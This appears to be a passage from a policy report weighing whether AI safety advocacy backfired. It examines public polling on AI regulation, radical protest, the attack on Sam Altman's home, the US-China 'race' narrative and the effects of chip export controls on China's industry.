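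About 65 per cent of 1,330 US adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). The party gap on this question was close to zero, compared with 65 to 76 points on other issues, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between invented sets of AI rules. People chose rules that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than the reverse, whether they were on the left or the right.

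Two Fox News polls show small signs of a partisan split in the opposite direction from Pew's earlier results. In the first, reported in December by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but Democrats were more in favour of this than Republicans. In the other, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Such gaps could widen, because President Trump opposes slowing AI down and, according to Nyhan's review, people take many of their beliefs from their own party's leaders.

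Warnings about AI had not seriously split the public by October 2026. An AP-NORC poll published that month in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the concern was bipartisan and that few people thought either party handled AI better.

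Such polls are not comparable enough to show a trend. In January, 59 per cent of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too fast, five points below AP-NORC's October figure. But Fox interviewed registered voters and asked about the use of AI, whereas AP-NORC interviewed all adults and asked about its development. Even identical wording does not make different polls comparable. Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, 11 points below the figure in the national poll that Kestin and Soares cite from the same year.

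Comparing one pollster's results on the same question is safer, but small changes still mean little. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a fall in confidence in federal AI regulation in Fox polls, from 39 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2026, as growing doubt. A typical Fox poll surveys about 1,000 voters, so a three-point fall could easily be chance.

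None of these polls can show what caused people's opinions. Since 2023, Americans have heard warnings about extinction, but they have also used chatbots, read about layoffs and seen data centres built near their homes. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it, but a general distrust of technology could explain both views. Still, the polls make it hard to believe that warnings have turned most of the public against regulating AI.

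The charge of divisiveness applies more to politicians than to voters. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. Hickok thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration has, while civil rights get too little attention. The attacks by Ted Cruz and David Sacks in 2024 and 2025 are consistent with this view, although both had other reasons to oppose AI rules.

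### Disruptive protest

Some campaigners go further than warnings. Members of Stop AI, for example, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that a group's radical tactics can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, described animal rights and climate movements. When one group used tactics such as destroying property, the moderate group gained support because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

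Real protests can also help the other side win elections. In a 2020 study of the American civil rights era, Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. Peaceful protests had tended to help the Democrats, especially when the police responded with violence. A moderate group could therefore become more popular while its policies became less likely to pass.

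The helpful effect also depends on the public being able to tell moderates from radicals. In the experiments, participants read separate descriptions of each group. In AI politics, opponents call think tanks, campaigners and protesters alike "doomers", which makes it easier to blame all of them for what one person does.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

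The public evidence of a motive is limited. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The posts give Lehane's claim some support, but many people have discussed the book without hurting anyone, and someone already inclined to violence might have found another cause. A statement to the police, or private messages from the days before the attack, would be much stronger evidence.

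Lehane goes beyond the attacker's motive and also blames the way advocates talk. But a calm forecast that AI will probably kill everyone could also drive somebody to violence, so milder language might not have prevented the attack. Advocates who believe the forecast can condemn violence and explain why it would not work, but they can't make the forecast sound harmless. Lehane also has an interest in the matter, since these advocates want laws that would bind OpenAI.

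The questions in the October AP-NORC poll were about AI rather than the people who warn about it, so the results cannot show whether the attack damaged advocates' reputation. If warnings contributed to the attack, an evaluator should count the danger to Altman and anyone else in the house as a harm, even if public opinion did not change.

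## Whether China race analysis speeds up AI development

AI governance researchers have not only warned about extinction. Some have also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI, and critics say such warnings are helping to start the race they describe. The charge has five steps:

1. Analysts write that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI.
2. Officials come to believe it.
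3. They drop safety rules or spend more on AI, so as not to lose.
4. China sees this and speeds up in response.
5. The two countries are now racing, and the analysts appear to have been right all along.

An analyst who wanted AI to develop carefully would see this as a clear backfire, but one who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead might call the third step a success.

Researchers themselves first raised this worry. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of a race and of merely talking about one, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

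### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another. The second state arms in response, the first treats this as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted conflict.

AI is especially prone to this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that each country's investment signals aggressive intent to the other, then serves as more evidence that the race is real. It calls the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

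Here is an invented example of how one piece of analysis could start this. Suppose American officials score the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 6 | 3 |

If the officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that China is racing, the expected value is 6 for holding back and 4.8 for racing, so they hold back. Then they read an influential report and conclude that the chance is 70 per cent. Holding back is now worth 3 and racing 3.9, so they race, even if the report is wrong. Chinese officials who score the outcomes the same way will see the Americans racing and race too. Both countries end up with 3 instead of the 10 they would have had if both had held back.

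But suppose that racing alone were worth 12 to the United States, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing would then be the better choice whatever China did, and the officials would race even without a report about China's intentions. Analysts can therefore do damage by overstating either the chance that China is racing or the value of winning. The second mistake may be worse, because better information about China would not correct it.

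### Who described a race

In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, released a preprint with Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. *When the chips are down* examines how technology companies and investors used the idea of a race to win the policies they wanted. Liu summarises the argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

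Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two of the think tanks in the story. Liu discloses these ties and names both think tanks, but the ties are still relevant because the article puts most of the blame on Silicon Valley.

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to seek government money and oppose restrictions. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One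 official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two defence contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

Organisations with AI safety funding became important under President Biden. Open Philanthropy supported both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In October 2022, his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Liu cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on these restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford.

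ChatGPT came out a month later, and three ideas then spread among officials: AGI might arrive soon, it might arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first might gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the China analyst Paul Triolo, describes how the worry in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a worry about China in particular.

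The closest link between a safety-funded organisation and the idea of speeding up AI development is a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. It proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying key chips to their rivals. Amodei credited the idea to a RAND draft, which shows where he found it but not whether the draft changed anyone's mind in government.

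The groups that talked about a race wanted very different things from it.

| Who | What they said the race required | Their own interest |
|---|---|---|
| People linked to CSET and RAND | Limits on China's access to chips | Influence and further grants |
| Anthropic | Chip limits, and faster development by democracies | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | More data centres, looser copyright rules and fewer state laws | Cheaper and faster growth |
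| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip exports | Chip sales |
| Andreessen Horowitz, and a Meta-funded group called the American Edge Project | Fewer AI rules at home | Lower costs for the companies they own or invest in |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Government contracts |

On this evidence, people from safety-funded organisations played a large role in the chip controls. It is harder to say what would have happened without their involvement. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had also called for tighter controls in 2021, which suggests the idea had other supporters. But Matheny had worked for that commission too, so it was not a fully independent source of pressure.

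Companies and investors made the case for loosening rules at home, and Liu's account doesn't show CSET or RAND asking for weaker safety rules. A literature review by He and Heeks finds that the story of an "AI cold war" was largely shaped by officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics in that literature say the story exaggerates China's capabilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

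### From restricting China to deregulating at home

Zuckerberg was already using China as an argument against regulation in 2018, four years before the chip controls. This is evidence against the view that analysts invented the race to justify the controls and companies then took it over to attack safety rules. Analysts may have added the claim that the race had a finish line, after which the loser could never catch up.

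In 2024, people cited the race with China to support several policies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, which was a call for a government project rather than weaker rules. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI".

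By then, companies had also begun to use China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes this as part of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. The head of DeepMedia AI, for example, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Opponents of American rules could therefore cite China as having either too few rules or too many.

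When President Trump took office in January 2025, deregulation became federal policy. He revoked Biden's AI order on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order. But Republicans had promised to do so long before R1 came out.

Companies then adapted their requests to the new government's language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reviews their submissions for the administration's AI Action Plan. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, citing national security. OpenAI warned that state rules could harm competitiveness and security, in a document that mentions China more than 30 times. The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in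 AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

Meanwhile, the meaning of winning the race had changed. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The administration later allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under conditions. Officials still used the analysts' word "race", but they had reversed part of the analysts' main policy.

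Some officials have said openly that speed should come before safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to build AI into a range of systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

The clearest case of the race argument stopping a rule came on 21 May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before its start. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that the order might "get in the way of that lead".

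This is good evidence of the reason Trump gave, but he may have been responding to powerful allies and used China as the justification. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying against the order. The delay was also short. The White House released a version of the order 12 days later, on 2 June, so any lasting harm would depend on what changed in the text in between.

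The argument does not always work, either. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws even though supporters said it was important for beating China.

### What China says it wants

The race story is weakest in its description of China's aims. China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is a plan to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. According to Liu, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

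China's public plans are not conclusive, because a government racing in secret would not say so in a five-year plan. A better test is whether China has centralized control of its computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI using the American approach would probably require. Liu reports no concerted move to do this. Such a move would be hard to hide completely, so its absence is stronger evidence against a secret race than the lack of any mention in public plans.

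The United States also appears to be ahead in funding. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered.

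There is evidence on the other side. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that China must master advanced chips. Wen Gao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, wrote in the state newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. These statements leave little doubt that China wants to be a leading AI power, but the only one about AGI comes from a company rather than the government.

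Rendall and colleagues weighed the public evidence again in October 2026 and concluded that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They also cited an NBC News report from a year earlier that people in China were starting to talk about it.

China may be holding back partly because its companies have few advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says a strategy of spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data. By the same reasoning, a bet on enormous computing power makes little sense for companies that are short of chips. If the shortage is holding China back, better access to chips could change its behaviour even if its stated aims stayed the same, so analysts should be careful about treating the AI+ plan as a permanent statement of intent.

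### How China has responded

Chinese officials clearly see some American policies as hostile. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the development of others. We would expect this reaction in a security dilemma. But the complaint was about attempts to hold China back, such as the chip controls, not about American companies moving too fast.

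China also softened its AI rules that month. Its draft measures on generative AI would have required a licence for every service before release, but the final version dropped this requirement. Abiri treats this as a Chinese version of giving up regulation to win a race. The retreat was limited, since the measures still require companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". It also came 18 months before Trump revoked Biden's order, so American deregulation did not cause it. Concern about the chip controls might have contributed, but a wish to help a new industry would explain the change just as well. Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revised rules because its decision-making is closed.

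The most direct evidence is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is specific and fits the charge well. But we can't tell from a single second-hand comment whether any Chinese policy changed, and the participant, speaking to an American visitor, had some reason to blame the Americans.

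Talk of a race can also damage cooperation even if it doesn't speed up AI development. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino et al., 2026) concludes from case studies of the United States, China and the European Union that competing national narratives create tensions that obstruct joint rules. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The rivalry did not rule out cooperation, though. In the same period, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

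### Whether racing could be right

Some analysts describe a race because they think there is one and that the United States should win it. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that AI systems will eventually do most AI research, which will speed up progress and make even a small lead keep growing. On this view, the leader will then be able to develop weapons that could easily disable an opponent's defences, perhaps including nuclear ones. If that is right, warning that China might get there first is useful to the public.

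Less dramatic concerns about China do not depend on AGI, and an analyst who reports on Chinese military AI is describing a real threat. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks officials are right to worry about the effects of advanced AI on weapons and the economy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the idea of a decisive race to AGI but agrees that the competition and its risks are real.

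The best safety argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver". The country could use part of its lead to make its systems safe and still finish first. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres.

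Whether this works depends on how much time for safety research a race adds and how much it removes. Suppose that without a race the United States would build superintelligence in eight years, six months ahead of China. A race shortens this to four years but increases the lead to 12 months. Safety researchers gain six months at the end and lose 48 months before that. The trade is worthwhile only if each extra month at the end is worth at least eight earlier months. Aschenbrenner might say it is, because researchers could study very advanced systems directly and use them to help with the work. Someone who thinks safety depends on slow progress in basic science, or on new laws and institutions, would probably disagree.

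The lead may also be too short to use. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that moving faster can even help competitors, who learn from each release what is possible. They acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades. But those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, while AI methods spread through papers, hiring and theft.

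AI that improves itself could be an exception. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit any lead it produced. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously and think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, since AI agents now do much of the engineering. If they are right, a small lead could matter a great deal, but losing control of the system that produced it would also matter a great deal.

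Rendall and colleagues list what else would have to go right: China would have to accept falling behind without attacking, the US government would have to use its lead for safety, and nobody in the United States could use the technology to seize power at home. They doubt that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. That doubt is harder to defend in December 2026 than it was in 2025, because the White House has now told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

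People from CSET and RAND supported chip controls, but analysts don't control how others use their work, and it would be unfair to blame them for every lobbyist who mentions China. Still, a theory of harm written in 2018 could have included this risk. *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, co-written that year by Remco Zwetsloot, who later ran the Horizon Fellowship, had already described it. Samm Sacks describes an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Analysts who know this can at least state which kind of rivalry a report is about, and say outright that limits on China's chips are no reason to drop safety rules at home.

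### What voters make of the race

If talk of a race works by frightening the public, it should show up in experiments and polls. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a test that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. They told American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

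- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
- **Risks of an arms race.** The race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people evidently saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China.

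The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer. The only notable result was that the article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but did not have this effect, which makes the result a little suspicious. Musk's words may have been more persuasive, or the result may be partly due to chance.

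Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of that message itself. The results suggest that once people have heard it, a further call to beat China adds little to their support for an arms build-up, while explaining the dangers may reduce that support.

Pollsters have recently asked voters more directly to choose between safety and speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, most voters also wanted the United States to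 keep its lead and slow China down.

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Thirty-six per cent of all respondents thought China was ahead, and 12 per cent thought the United States was.

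Many Americans believe they are behind China on AI, yet most voters still prefer stricter rules. This counts against politicians' claims that the public wants speed. It also counts against one version of the charge against analysts, that their work frightens voters into demanding deregulation. If talk of a race weakens safety rules, it probably does so through officials and lobbyists, who can ignore a preference that decides few people's votes.

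### Which steps have evidence

| Step | What is documented | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts describe a race | Some safety-funded analysts did, as did companies, investors and contractors | That officials would have heard much less about a race without the analysts |
| Officials adopt the idea | Officials under both Biden and Trump used it | That analysts persuaded them, except on chip controls, where the link is fairly strong |
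| Rules go or spending rises | Trump and others gave China as a reason for removing or delaying rules | That they would have kept the rules otherwise |
| China responds | Chinese officials complained about American restrictions | That China developed AI faster or more carelessly because of American talk of a race |
| The race becomes real | Both countries compete hard in AI | That they are racing to superintelligence, and that the description caused it |

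If each inference in the last column had a 60 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain would have about an 8 per cent chance of being right. The 60 per cent is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why a story can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. However, part of the chain can do harm without the rest, as a weaker American safety rule would even if China never reacted to it.

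China race analysis probably had only a small effect on the speed of AI development. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That increase is less than 0.2 per cent of the about $650 billion that big technology companies would invest in AI in 2026, according to an estimate cited in Chan's testimony. Those companies had ample commercial reasons to invest. Biden's order mainly required developers to report on safety, so revoking it would not have made their models arrive much sooner.

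The harm to safety policy is more believable. Talk of a race with China gave officials an easy reason to reject rules and made things harder for people in both countries who wanted to cooperate. Companies and investors deserve most of the blame, because they asked for weaker rules and were citing China as a reason before safety-funded analysts had much influence. The analysts' share of the blame is largest for the idea that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world permanently, and for the chip controls that followed from it.

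## Whether chip export controls strengthened China's industry

Safety-funded researchers had more influence on the chip controls than on any other part of American policy towards China. Critics say the controls backfired by giving China a reason to build the industry they were supposed to hold back. This charge is easier to check than most, since analysts can count chips and compare their speeds. But the controls could weaken China for several years and still strengthen it later, so the answer depends on when analysts measure.

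### What the controls restrict

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Companies had to suspend some of their work in China at once, as Ambrose reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022).

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three aims of the US controls in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The US government wanted to deny China high-end chips, the equipment it would need to make its own, and the parts it would need to build that equipment itself. The government tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

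CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had helped make the case for export controls. It found that the Chinese military relied on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. One of its fellows, Emily Weinstein, proposed a new export control regime to a commission that advises Congress. Jason Matheny was in the White House science office, and Saif Khan, a former CSET researcher, had been working on technology at the National Security Council since April 2021.

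The controls also had powerful supporters who did not come from CSET, including Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The first Trump administration had already begun restricting chipmaking equipment. Without the researchers, the United States would probably still have adopted some controls, but perhaps later or more narrowly.

### Less computing power for China

The research group Epoch AI compared Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it on paper.

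| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newest chips are about seven times as fast as Huawei's best, and the gap should reach roughly 17-fold in 2027.

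Controls on equipment and memory explain much of this. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Chinese factories also make too little high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's software is also a problem, but the controls did not cause it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

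China would have had far more computing power if it could have kept buying chips freely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei will produce. Some of that revenue came from products other than AI chips, but even a tenth of Nvidia's output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China still buys some Nvidia chips, and Huawei has smaller Chinese rivals, so the real loss is smaller than these figures suggest.

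### More demand for Chinese chips

The controls also removed Nvidia, Huawei's strongest competitor, from much of the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced AI chips before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Four smaller Chinese suppliers had another 19 per cent, bringing the five Chinese companies' share to 47 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the domestic share slightly higher.

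These shares count chips regardless of computing power, and a company can gain share even when the market is short of supply. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, so Huawei's growth offset at most about half of Nvidia's decline.

Demand for Chinese chips has continued since the US lifted part of the ban. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip it could previously sell there. By then, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead. McGuire had argued that an earlier Chinese refusal of American chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. That explanation looks weaker now that the Chinese government still prefers domestic chips after the US has offered better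 ones.

The strongest evidence that the controls spurred China's industry concerns chipmaking equipment. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers supplied 10 to 15 per cent of their home market, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share reached 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. This is a poor result for the third American aim, which was to stop China from developing its own tools. But CSIS thinks the gains probably came from equipment for older kinds of chip, which does little to help Huawei make better AI chips.

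A ban on selling chips to China creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. The chip ban would have been much more likely to backfire without the ban on equipment and memory.

### Smuggling and foreign parts

Huawei's success depends partly on foreign components. A teardown of the 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had used shell companies to trick TSMC into making the processors. CSIS reports that TSMC made 2 million of them, and McGuire says nearly 3 million.

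Chinese companies bought most of their foreign high-bandwidth memory before export controls covered it. They bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes this year will contain stockpiled or smuggled memory, though it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. A market share of 28 per cent therefore overstates what China's own industry can do.

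People also smuggle finished chips. Singapore has charged three men over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which they allegedly bought under false pretences and sent to Malaysia. Chips are small and factories make millions of them, so many cases probably go undetected. Chipmaking machines are fewer, heavier and hard to install without the manufacturer's help. CSIS criticises the controls overall but accepts that restrictions on this equipment can work.

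Smuggling is unlikely to close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI modelled Huawei smuggling in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it. That would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are much closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are to American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score matched one that the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

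Even this figure depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the model for download on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better Chinese model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting from then gives a gap of 52 days. The gap also varies with the ability tested. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, the best downloadable model for cybersecurity, also Chinese, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

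On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and this year's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Three models are too few to establish a firm trend, but there is no sign that Chinese developers are falling further back as the chip gap widens. They may be using older or smuggled Nvidia chips, and the controls let them rent American chips through cloud services. They can also copy published methods.

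This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped the controls would give the United States a long lead. The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have drawn level if they had more chips. Computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, neither of which is measured in Raschka's comparison. American companies may have better unreleased models, which would make the real gap wider.

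### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. In 2014 and 2015 it launched a programme that has since received about $150 billion in public money. The target was for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30 per cent. The controls can be responsible only for what they added to this effort.

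CSIS has a plausible account of what the controls added. Chinese manufacturers had resisted government pressure to buy domestic chips and tools because foreign ones were better. The controls made foreign suppliers seem unreliable, which gave manufacturers their own reason to switch. The timing fits, since the share of Chinese tools rose quickly only after 2022. But eight years of subsidies may also have started to produce better tools by then, and the government was ordering some companies to buy Chinese.

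*Backfire* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, goes further. It argues that export controls made Huawei more innovative and cost American companies more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. But it mostly concerns the earlier controls on Huawei, which began in 2019. It also says Huawei had been preparing for such measures since 2012, so the October 2022 rule can't have prompted that work. Huawei's recovery was also uneven. Its share of the world smartphone market fell from 20 per cent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had risen to only 4 per cent by the end of 2024.

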